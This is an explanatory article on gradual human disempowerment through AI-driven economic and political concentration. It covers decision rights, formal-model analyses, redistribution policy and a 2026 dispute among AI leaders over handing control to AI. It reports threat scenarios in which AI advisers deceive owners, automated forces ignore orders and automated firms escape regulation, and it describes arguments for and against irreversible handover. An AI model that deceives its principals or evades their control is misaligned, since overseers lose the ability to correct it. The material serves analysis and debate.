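# Gradual Disempowerment Through Economic and Political Concentration

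## Human decision rights and how AI could concentrate power

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without anyone seizing power. It is part of a wider discussion of concentration driven by artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a shift of income, ownership or political power towards fewer people because AI does work that people used to do. Economists have mostly studied how such a shift would affect incomes, while researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI have worried more about who would be left making decisions. A society could have good reason to worry about one of these problems and little reason to worry about the other.

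### Income, ownership and decision rights

Income is the money a household receives in a year, from wages, rents, dividends, pensions or benefits. Ownership is a legal claim on assets such as a house, land or shares in a company. Decision rights are the power to make, veto or reverse choices about resources and rules, by law or in practice. Owning something usually brings some decision rights, but people hold many others unrelated to property.

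A hypothetical household shows how far income and ownership can diverge from decision rights. One partner handles insurance claims and the other drives a delivery van. Together they earn 60,000 a year, pay 12,000 of it in tax and have a pension fund that holds shares. Then AI takes over both kinds of work, and the couple lose their jobs. The government now collects a great deal of tax from the companies that run the AI and sends the couple 70,000 a year, tax-free. Their pension fund doubles in value. In income and ownership, they are better off than they have ever been.

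People who no longer work and live on a government payment have less say over other people's choices than they used to. When they had jobs, they could quit, strike or refuse to apply a rule that cheated customers, and employers had to take that into account. They spend more now than they did then, but if total spending has tripled, their share of it has fallen by about half, so firms have less reason to design products for them. They can still vote, but they are in a weaker position if a vote goes against them, because the government no longer needs their taxes or their work and can cut the payment they live on.

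In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Richard Ngo (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others are hostile, which is roughly what this couple has lost. Ngo adds that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to see and count, while economic frameworks struggle to capture the longer-term value of autonomy. Household income statistics, for example, would record the couple's story as a success because they don't measure autonomy.

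Decision rights can also shift without any shift in money. When a country extends the vote to people who didn't have it, for example, they gain a say in its decisions even if nobody's income changes.

### Where ordinary people's decision rights lie

Most people never run a company or a government ministry. They have influence through a few other channels, several of which they seldom think of as power.

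| Decision right | How people use it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or withdrawing work | Quitting, striking, turning down a job | The employer loses output until it finds a replacement |
| Spending | Choosing one seller over another, boycotting | Firms need the revenue |
| Owning | Selling, lending or holding back an asset, voting shares | Courts and police enforce property law |
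| Voting | Electing and removing governments, deciding referendums | Officials count honestly and losers leave office |
| Holding office | Serving as a legislator, judge, juror, councillor or civil servant | The law reserves a choice for a person, who has the time and knowledge to make it |
| Disobeying orders | A soldier refuses to fire, a clerk refuses to process an unlawful instruction | Whoever gave the order cannot carry it out alone |

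People rarely have to use these rights for them to work. An employer who expects a walkout may raise pay before anyone walks out, so a count of strikes or boycotts understates how much influence workers and customers have.

People have power when they can withhold work, spending or obedience from somebody who needs it. Voting, owning property and holding office rest on law, but they also depend on people, because people have to carry out the law. When soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds in 1917, the Tsar had the same legal powers as the week before, but he could no longer enforce them. Similarly, an election result binds a defeated president partly because the police and the army would not follow a president who ignored it. Machines that did the work of soldiers and clerks would therefore affect the legal rights in the table too, even if no legislature amended a law.

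### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

A manager might have to approve every purchase in her department. With five requests a week, she reads each one and turns some down. With two hundred, she signs whatever her staff put in front of her, because rejecting requests she has not read would probably do more harm than approving them. Her staff then make the decisions in practice, although she still has the formal right to make them.

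Aghion and Tirole turn this into a small model. A principal (the manager) and an agent (her subordinate) can carry out one project or none. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, the agent does so with probability *e*, and both find it costly to raise their chances. A principal who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows them, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. She accepts the proposal, since she would otherwise have to do nothing or choose blindly, and some of the projects are very bad. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

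*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5, the agent settles 10% of the cases. If the principal becomes so busy that *E* falls to 0.1, while the agent's knowledge improves until *e* is 0.9, he settles 81% of them, even though the contract between them has not changed.

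She may have good reasons for this. If *α* is close to 1, she gives up little and saves herself the effort of investigating the projects. Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. They show that urgent decisions and having several superiors share oversight tend to strengthen the agent's position, as overload does.

The model describes people in organisations, but it also fits an official who supervises an AI system that knows far more than she does about the matter she is deciding. Like the manager with two hundred requests, she may well be sensible to approve what the system proposes in each case. Two of the model's assumptions then become much more important. The first is that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal. The second is that a principal who keeps formal authority can always overrule the agent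 once she is informed. She can usually get informed about a human subordinate's work if she really tries, but if no human can follow a machine's work, perhaps she cannot get informed however hard she tries. She would then lack the information she needs to use her right to overrule the machine.

Ownership has the same weakness. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders often have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate. The couple's pension fund could double in value without giving them any more influence over the companies it holds.

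### Why AI may differ from earlier automation

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and most people in rich countries ended up with higher incomes and more political rights than their ancestors. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why that record may be a poor guide to the future. Mechanisation took over much physical labour in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers later took over much routine data processing. Each wave left large areas of work that only humans could do, so displaced workers could move into jobs where employers needed them, though often after years of hardship. Farm labourers who became factory workers could still withhold their labour, and in many countries they formed unions and went on strike.

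AI might close off that route. If it matches human intelligence across the board, it could take over the new tasks as well as the old ones, leaving no large area of work for people to move to. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many AI innovations to complement at least some jobs, but they think AI is more likely to substitute for labour overall. They also report the opposite view, which they attribute to the economist Robert Gordon among others, that AI is only the latest wave in the same long process. When they wrote, AI beat humans only in particular fields such as chess and Go, so the disagreement was almost entirely about the future. It has more practical relevance now that AI systems can work across many kinds of task.

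The labour share, the usual measure of how much an economy pays for human work, is the percentage of national income that goes to wages. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and ideas. If national income is 100 and wages are 60, the labour share is 60%. The share can fall even when pay rises. For example, if national income grows to 300 and wages grow to 90, workers earn 50% more, but the labour share halves to 30%.

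In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, machines substitute perfectly for workers. Each additional machine earns what it adds to output, but it also makes labour more plentiful relative to traditional capital, which moves income from workers to the owners of that capital. In the long run, firms can build more machine labour, so the gains flow to the owners of whatever is in fixed supply, such as land.

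The labour share is a crude measure of decision rights. It counts a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage alike, so it could hold steady even if most people's work became worthless, as long as a few people's work became far more valuable. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. The labour share covers only what employers pay, and does not directly measure votes or property. It is used here only to indicate how much production depends on people. If it approached zero, production would hardly depend on them, and they would have no leverage from threatening to stop working.

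### How the idea developed

Korinek and Stiglitz regarded income distribution as the main economic challenge from AI and set aside the political issues, which they said might be even harder. Their closing section supposes that people do not, or cannot, assert ownership over highly intelligent AI, which then acts for itself. At first everyone gains from trade, because AI mostly needs resources such as silicon that people care little about. As AI entities multiply, they compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what ordinary people can pay. People who own some of these resources are tempted to sell, because they may be less patient than the AI entities and because the AI entities can offer more than any human buyer. Eventually many people decide they cannot afford children, and the population shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring humans from selling such resources to AI, which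 would create a kind of human "reservation". They admit that the discussion takes some suspension of disbelief, but it describes how humans could lose control through a long series of voluntary sales at good prices, without theft or a coup.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar problem from the perspective of AI safety. Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly but badly for other goals, and that machine learning widens this gap. Police forces get better at reducing reported crime without necessarily reducing actual crime, and investors get better at increasing their wealth on paper without necessarily gaining effective control over resources. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they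 have succeeded. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these investors have formal authority but no real authority.

In Christiano's scenario, people get richer for a while, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. He concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the everyday difficulty of getting subordinates to follow instructions. This makes the scenario plausible but hard to test, because the same observations fit a society with ordinary problems. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. In that case, people can discover suddenly that they have lost control, when military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

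In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) shift attention from single AI systems to whole companies, describing a "production web" of fully automated firms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story more simply. No firm plans to do without people, but each automates one department at a time to save money, starting with procurement and then production scheduling. Automated firms then prefer to deal with one another because human counterparts slow them down, and firms that still rely on people lose business. Eventually, the automated mine supplies the automated factory, which supplies the automated shipping line, which buys its fuel and ships from other firms in the web.

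At that point the firms need people neither as workers nor as customers, so people can no longer influence them by refusing to work or buy. Cheap and impressive products still reach the rest of the world for a time, and even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or appeasing it. When governments notice and try to regulate, automated industries leave or stop trading with them, and voters blame the politicians for the lost jobs and tax revenue. No data accompanies this scenario. Its weakest part is probably the failure of regulation, which depends on countries acting one by one. Industries would find it much harder to abandon a large bloc acting together.

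In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the idea its present name in *Gradual Disempowerment* and extended it from firms to culture and states. They argued that institutions have served people largely because they needed people to take part. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in Shaun Raviv's CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

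People disagree about whether votes, property and public office would still give most people real authority if firms, armies and governments could run without their work. Those who expect this authority to last see mainly a problem of distributing the proceeds. Others expect people to lose it gradually until they have no realistic way to regain it, but disagree about whether a small group of humans would end up in control or no humans at all.

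## How a temporary welfare loss differs from a persistent loss of choice

Suppose AI puts many people out of work, and parliament takes twenty years to agree on new taxes and benefits. The hardship during those years is a normal-state harm, a loss of welfare that people suffer while their institutions still work and can correct it. In a persistent loss of choice, people lose decision rights and any realistic means of regaining them. They may be no poorer on the day this happens, but the continuation value of their situation falls. Continuation value is the expected value of everything that can still follow from a situation, including the choices it leaves open.

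### A model with two states

A simple model puts both harms on one scale. A society is either in a normal state or in a bad state, in which most people have lost their decision rights. It falls from the normal state into the bad one at a yearly rate *h* and returns at a yearly rate *g*, the recovery rate. In the bad state, it loses *d* units of welfare a year. Later losses count for less because they are discounted at a yearly rate *r*.

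*L* is the total expected loss, discounted to today, for a society in the normal state, and *M* is the same total for a society in the bad state. Multiplying either total by *r* converts it to an equivalent yearly loss, just as a debt of 1,000 at 2% costs 20 a year in interest.

In the normal state the society has lost nothing yet, so its yearly cost is only the risk of falling. That is the rate *h* times the extra loss a fall would bring:

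*rL* = *h*(*M* − *L*).

In the bad state it loses *d* every year, less the value of its chance of getting out:

*rM* = *d* − *g*(*M* − *L*).

Subtracting the first equation from the second and collecting terms gives

*M* − *L* = *d* / (*r* + *h* + *g*),

which is the continuation value a society loses at the moment it falls. Putting this back into the first equation gives the expected loss of a society that is still in the normal state:

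*L* = *hd* / (*r*(*r* + *h* + *g*)).

The figures below are invented for illustration. The normal-state harm is sure to happen and causes a loss of 10 a year for 20 years. The loss of decision rights is six times as bad in each year it lasts (*d* = 60), but it has only a 0.5% chance of starting in any given year (*h*), or roughly a one-in-ten chance over the first 20 years.

| Harm | Cost at *r* = 2% | Cost at *r* = 5% |
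|---|---|---|
| Losing 10 a year for 20 years | 165 | 126 |
| Risk of losing 60 a year, no recovery | 600 | 109 |
| Risk of losing 60 a year, recovery rate 5% | 200 | 57 |

At a discount rate of 2%, the expected loss from the risk without recovery is more than three times the loss from the 20 lean years. A recovery rate of 5% a year cuts that expected loss by two thirds. The bad state then lasts 20 years on average, the same as the lean period, and in the long run a society would spend about 9% of its time there. Without recovery, the society would eventually enter the bad state and never leave.

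At a 5% discount rate, the lean years become the worse harm; the two harms are equal at about 4.5%. Most of the loss from the bad state lies far in the future, and discounting shrinks distant losses most. A loss 50 years away counts for 37% of its size at 2%, but only 8% at 5%. So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about which harm deserves more attention. There are decent reasons to discount, such as the chance that something else ends the society first. But at 5%, a harm to someone living a century from now counts for less than 1% of the same harm today, and the economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is ethically indefensible to count people's welfare for less merely because it comes later.

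The model treats the two harms as separate, though one may make the other more likely. If the lean years also doubled the risk of falling into the unrecoverable state, to 1% a year for as long as they lasted, the expected loss from that state (at *r* = 2%) would rise from 600 to about 780. This increase of 180 is larger than the direct loss of 165 from the lean years. A normal-state harm can therefore matter mainly through its effect on *h*, even when people would recover from the harm itself. The model also keeps *h* and *g* constant, which is surely too simple, since a society that has been without decision rights for fifty years may find them harder to regain than one that lost them recently.

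### When a loss counts as permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two requirements for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans: they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation of decisions and loss of control for a limited period do not meet this test. People who worry about AI often call a loss permanent without showing why nobody could undo it.

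The standard for meaningful influence here is modest. People need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape what AI systems are for, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They need not supervise every action or understand every component, just as the public can change airline safety rules without being able to fly a plane.

In the two-state model, a society enters the bad state when people lose influence, and the recovery rate *g* falls to zero when they lose the means of restoring that influence. These two losses need separate evidence. Observing that people have little influence shows that the society is in the bad state, but it shows very little about *g*. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a given date does not show that the loss is permanent, so even thirty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

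To show that AI-driven concentration had caused a persistent loss of choice, one would have to show that people could no longer influence what mattered, and that courts, elections, strikes and everything else they might try had stopped working. Concentration alone establishes neither condition. Around 1880, Standard Oil controlled roughly nine tenths of American oil refining. Ownership stayed extremely concentrated for a generation, but the courts still worked and the company's owners could not ignore them. In 1911, the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up.

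The definition doesn't specify how influence is shared among people, a gap that Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. If one family controlled all the AI and eight billion people had no say, humanity would in a sense still be in charge, but most of those eight billion would have suffered a persistent loss of choice. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to groups of people as well as to the species.

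In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) think the second condition would follow quickly from the first. They expect AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task to take over key decisions, partly because people may voluntarily give up decision power to become more efficient and keep up with competitors. They expect the takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than human ones. This difference in growth is a good reason to think people could not win back control from an AI that resisted, but a weaker reason to expect irreversibility if the AI would return control when asked. In that case, the recovery rate would depend more on whether people still wanted control and could agree to ask for it.

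### The value of keeping a choice open

A decision right can be valuable even if nobody is using it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this idea precise in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which is about whether to develop a natural area. Planners who preserve a valley can still build on it later, but they can't restore it once they build. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value, building now has an extra drawback, because it removes their chance to act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this drawback exists even for planners who don't mind risk.

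The same reasoning applies to handing over decisions. In another example with invented numbers, a country can give AI final authority over its courts either now or in ten years. Doing it now brings a gain of 4 over those ten years. After that, there is a 70% chance that AI courts prove better than human ones, a gain of 50, and a 30% chance that they prove worse, a loss of 80. By then everyone can see which it is.

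If the handover is irreversible, doing it now is worth 4 + 35 − 24 = 15 on average, which is better than never doing it. Waiting is worth 35, or 20 more than handing over now, because a country that waits hands over only if the AI courts turn out to be better. If the country could take its courts back, handing over now would be worth 4 + 35 = 39, so it should do so. The AI courts have the same prospects in both cases, and the right decision differs only because one handover can be undone.

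The difference of 24 between the reversible and irreversible handovers is the option value. It would be zero if the country learned nothing by waiting, and there is some reason to worry that this could happen. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check what AI does will become the scarcest resource in the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.) They expect automation to erode that capacity, because experts learn their trade by doing junior work, and firms automate junior work first. If a country automated the work of law clerks and junior barristers while it considered what to do about its courts, it might have few people left after ten years who could judge whether the AI courts were any good.

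Waiting can also destroy options. If AI could cure a disease ten years sooner, the people who die of it in the meantime are an irreversible loss. A firm that waits while its rivals automate may go bankrupt before it can use what it has learned, so each firm would be sensible not to wait. But no single firm has a reason to count the option that waiting preserves for society, which might be worth a great deal.

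### Whether people who live well have lost anything

The illustration assumed that people without decision rights lose 60 a year. If they live as well as before, *d* may be zero, and then the expected loss is also zero, however small the chance of recovery. Someone who thinks so can accept everything above and still not mind relative disempowerment, which is losing one's share of influence while living well.

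Amartya Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985) gives one reason to care about a loss of choice even when people are well off. Sen distinguished well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person, from agency, which is the ability to pursue whatever goals the person has reason to value, including goals that bring no personal benefit. A couple who live comfortably on a government payment may want to stop a war their government started. They could have high well-being but hardly any agency, and a larger payment would not fix that. Sen also argued that having options changes the value of an outcome. For example, a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but their situations differ because the person who fasts could have eaten.

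Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the problem is domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they do. A slave with a kind master may live undisturbed for years but still has to keep the master's favor. On this view, the couple are already unfree if the government can cut their payment whenever it likes and they can do nothing about it, even if the government never cuts it.

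Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master will certainly never interfere has lost no freedom that matters. In the model, Pettit would put *d* above zero from the first day, while these critics would count only the risk that the master's kindness ends. That risk may be large enough for the two sides to agree in practice. Even if the kindness has only a 1% chance of ending each year, it will probably end within a century.

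Under the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, trade leads to an efficient outcome if everything that matters has a price and nobody is powerful enough to set prices. Efficient means that no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Perrier (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economies* that the theorem implicitly assumes people choose for themselves, based on preferences they already have, and use tools that make no choices. That assumption fails when AI chooses for people or shapes what they want.

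In the usual version of the theorem, a person's welfare depends on a bundle of goods, *x*, so the couple loses no welfare if AI agents do all their choosing and fill their house with things they like. Perrier makes welfare depend on *x*, on the person's rights *r* (here not a discount rate) and on the institutions *s* under which people choose and delegate. This is because satisfying a desire that somebody else planted in you is worth less than satisfying one you formed yourself, and because people value having real options, beyond whatever they end up choosing. Perrier finds that the market result still holds if everything that affects autonomy has a price or if institutions assign it, govern it or keep it fixed.

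Even the amended theorem compares only outcomes under the same institutions. It can be used to identify problems with how people trade under one constitution, but not to decide whether to replace that constitution with another, as a move from elected governments to AI rule would do. The theorem shows how an efficient market could leave people with too little autonomy, but it does not quantify autonomy or settle the size of *d*.

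Perrier draws on a result about rights and preferences from Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In Sen's example, a prude wants nobody to read a racy novel, but would rather read it himself than let another man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to read it instead. If each decides only about his own reading, the other man reads the book and the prude does not, though both would have preferred the reverse. An AI manager that gave people the outcome they all preferred would hand the novel to the prude, and each man would lose his say over what he reads.

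All of this assumes that the people concerned live well, which may be hard to know. Catalini and colleagues describe a possible "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but less and less of it is what people wanted, much as in Christiano's scenario. This is a prediction from a model, and they think investment in checking AI's work could prevent it. But if it happened, people who had lost the ability to check that work might also be slow to find out that they were not living well.

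### The case for handing decisions to aligned AI

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. The objection depends largely on AI being aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it serves actually want. Davidson argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in every respect. The essay compares human decision-making in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and concludes that it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". Davidson cares much more about whether decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted, than about who makes them.

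In the two-state model, this would make *d* negative, meaning that the "bad" state would be the better one and each year of delay would reduce welfare. This is a serious possibility for anyone who thinks governments often blunder into wars and neglect preventable diseases. Davidson calls the post rough notes and wants strong evidence of deep alignment first.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under the post by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, no human has real power over it and officials rubber-stamp its proposals. If it serves particular people, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. This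 seems a fair answer as long as officials can still change the AI's goals, but it works less well once they depend on the same AI to tell them whether those goals need changing.

The co-author also doubted that formal power remains effective, citing the British monarchy, where much is done in the King's name that he does not decide. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as evidence that rulers lose power without noticing. The monarchy still shows that formal authority can last for centuries after real authority has gone.

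Another reply in the same discussion is that leaders might knowingly hand over control, even to AI that isn't aligned with them in the long run. They could accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI can do anything with what they controlled. This is less strange if they discount the future. Someone who discounts at 5% a year but otherwise values every year equally would be giving up less than 1% of the total value, and at 2% about 14%. Davidson responded that this involves misalignment, because with aligned AI the leaders could hand over to a system that went on representing them. That is true, but people who care little about what happens in a hundred years may not give up anything extra to get such a system.

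In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects on grounds of consent to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this alignment, and asks what democracy would mean afterwards and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. Better decisions by the AI would not supply that agreement, just as governing competently would not supply it after a coup.

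Much of Davidson's argument still holds if people delegate decisions but keep the right to take them back. A patient can follow a doctor's advice every time and still be free to change doctors. A well-aligned AI should respect such a right, so people would get the better decisions without a persistent loss of choice. They would be worse off when they used the right badly, as the comparison with the ten-year-old suggests they might, but it would protect them if they were wrong about the AI. Because it is so hard to confirm that a very capable system is aligned, this protection seems worth the harm from those bad decisions, at least until people have much better evidence than they have now.

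It may be hard to keep delegation revocable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that unless people refrain from building superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability), every alternative to handing it control is either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal from the researcher Boaz Barak to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor other AI. By Mowshowitz's account, even this would need a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, delegation that people can revoke will eventually become permanent, and the real choice comes before anyone builds superintelligence.

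### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

These arguments reached the heads of the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

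A week later, in an article for the news site Axios titled *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The employees reportedly argue, in a similar way to Davidson, that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less, and that the same should go for other decisions AI makes better.

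Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

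Executives at rival companies supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei responded the day the Axios report came out. Castro quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, just as an autocrat's quick decisions would not justify autocracy. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving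 a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagree about how much the denial settled. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have stated such support more explicitly. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thinks Axios framed the matter uncharitably, since people who use AI already leave some decisions to it. The remarks that Axios quoted are mostly about particular kinds of decision, so they don't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. It is harder to judge from outside what Anthropic's employees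 think, because the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

Amodei's distinction is useful for a single decision. A self-driving car takes over the steering, but voters can still ban it, so by Sienicki and Sienicki's test nobody has lost anything permanently. The distinction becomes less clear as delegated tasks add up. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that many delegations, each reasonable, could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change the rules. Weapons are probably the hardest case. Mills reports that Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A weapon that carries out an order is completing a task, but it also replaces a soldier who could have refused, as soldiers in Petrograd did.

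## The view that concentration is a problem of distribution

On one view, AI-driven concentration is a harm that a normally functioning state can correct. AI makes the economy much richer, too few people receive the gains, and the government taxes those gains to compensate everyone else. If it fails, voters can replace it. People who hold this view can accept that AI will disrupt most people's working lives and still expect elections, courts and tax offices to cope.

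### When winners can compensate losers

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then takes over much of the work. Output rises to 300, but wages fall to 30, so the owners receive 270. A tax of about 11% on the owners' income, given to the workers, would bring them back to 60. A tax of about 56% would give them 180, which restores their old share of output, and the owners would still have three times what they started with.

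Korinek and Stiglitz show that if markets work well and redistribution costs nothing, new technology can always make some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. They stress that this won't necessarily happen, because it depends on taxes, laws and institutions. Workers who expect no compensation have good reason to resist the technology, as the Luddites resisted textile machinery in England.

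Redistribution has a cost because people respond to taxes by hiding income, moving capital abroad or investing less. If half of what the government takes from owners is lost this way, it must take 60 to give workers 30. With output at 300, the workers are back at 60 and the owners keep 210, so the owners still gain and the workers lose nothing. If AI had raised output only to 110, with wages again at 30, the owners would keep 20 of their 80, less than they had before AI. The argument for compensation therefore depends heavily on growth.

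Korinek and Stiglitz think full compensation is probably possible, though they can't rule out the bad case. Governments have tools besides taxes, such as shorter patents and stricter competition law. Some taxes also do little damage. If the gains go to landowners, for example, the government can tax land without reducing the amount of it. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that Bill Gates would have worked any less if the government had announced beforehand that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

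On this view, compensating workers who lose out to AI is consistent with a free market. People who did not yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would want insurance against a machine that destroyed the value of their work, and in an ideal market the winners would provide it. Nobody sold such insurance, partly because someone would have had to write the contract before anyone could describe AI. Taxes and transfers can make up for the missing insurance.

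The political half of the argument relies on workers being a majority. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that enlightened innovators in a democracy would support redistribution to keep voters from turning against the technology. In a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981, a flat tax that the government pays out in equal sums benefits anyone whose income is below average, as long as the tax does not shrink the economy too much. When a few very high incomes pull up the average, most voters are below it, and they gain more from the tax as the gap widens.

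The evidence for this prediction is mixed, since more unequal democracies do not reliably redistribute more. One possible reason, according to Korinek and Stiglitz, is that each innovator adds only a little to inequality, and so has more to gain from avoiding taxes and lobbying for exemptions than from placating voters. But in the example above, workers need to win only a ninth of the owners' income to be no worse off than before, and voters would fail to win that much only if they had very little political power.

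### Which taxes would still work

Governments now raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, which AI could shrink. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) find that taxes on consumption may become a primary source of revenue once AI displaces labour. But human consumption could also shrink as a tax base if autonomous AI systems used a growing share of what the economy produces. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) add that taxing the resources those systems accumulate may eventually become desirable.

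Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare a wider range of policies. In their model, production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and it needs thinking, which people or AI can supply. They consider three scenarios:

- **AI as a tool.** AI helps people but cannot replace them. Human thinking stays scarce as AI becomes abundant, so it keeps its share of income. Inequality rises at first, because few people own AI, and then falls back towards its old level.
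- **Some essential tasks automated.** People move into the tasks that AI cannot do. Those tasks hold back the rest of the economy, so they pay well. The rise in inequality may last longer, but it fades too.
- **All essential tasks automated.** The labour share falls towards zero. So does the share that goes to AI software, because firms can copy software onto every machine they have, which leaves the machines as the scarce ingredient. Almost all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

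Income inequality then depends on inequality of ownership, which is much greater. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

The table gives the long-run effects they find when the government pays out the revenue from each tax or permit as a universal basic income, an equal and unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital instead gives each person a stake in the country's capital. The effects go in the same direction in all three scenarios but matter most when AI does everything, because inequality then no longer falls by itself.

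| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | Fails if people can sell their stakes or buy up other people's |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | No change | Falls | Owners can hide capital or move it abroad |
| Permits to build computers and robots | No change | Falls | The government has to monitor construction closely |
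| Tax on energy or land | No change | Falls somewhat | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Falls somewhat | Misses output that AI systems use themselves |
| Tax on the use of AI software | No change | No change | Helps only while software earns a large share of income |

If everything were automated, a 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally as a basic income, would halve the spread of incomes. Someone who owned ten times the average amount of capital would go from ten times the average income to 5.5 times, while someone who owned nothing would go from zero to half the average. To keep the spread that narrow, the government would have to raise the basic income as fast as capital income grew, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for slower increases. Universal basic capital avoids this particular dispute because each person's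 stake grows with the economy.

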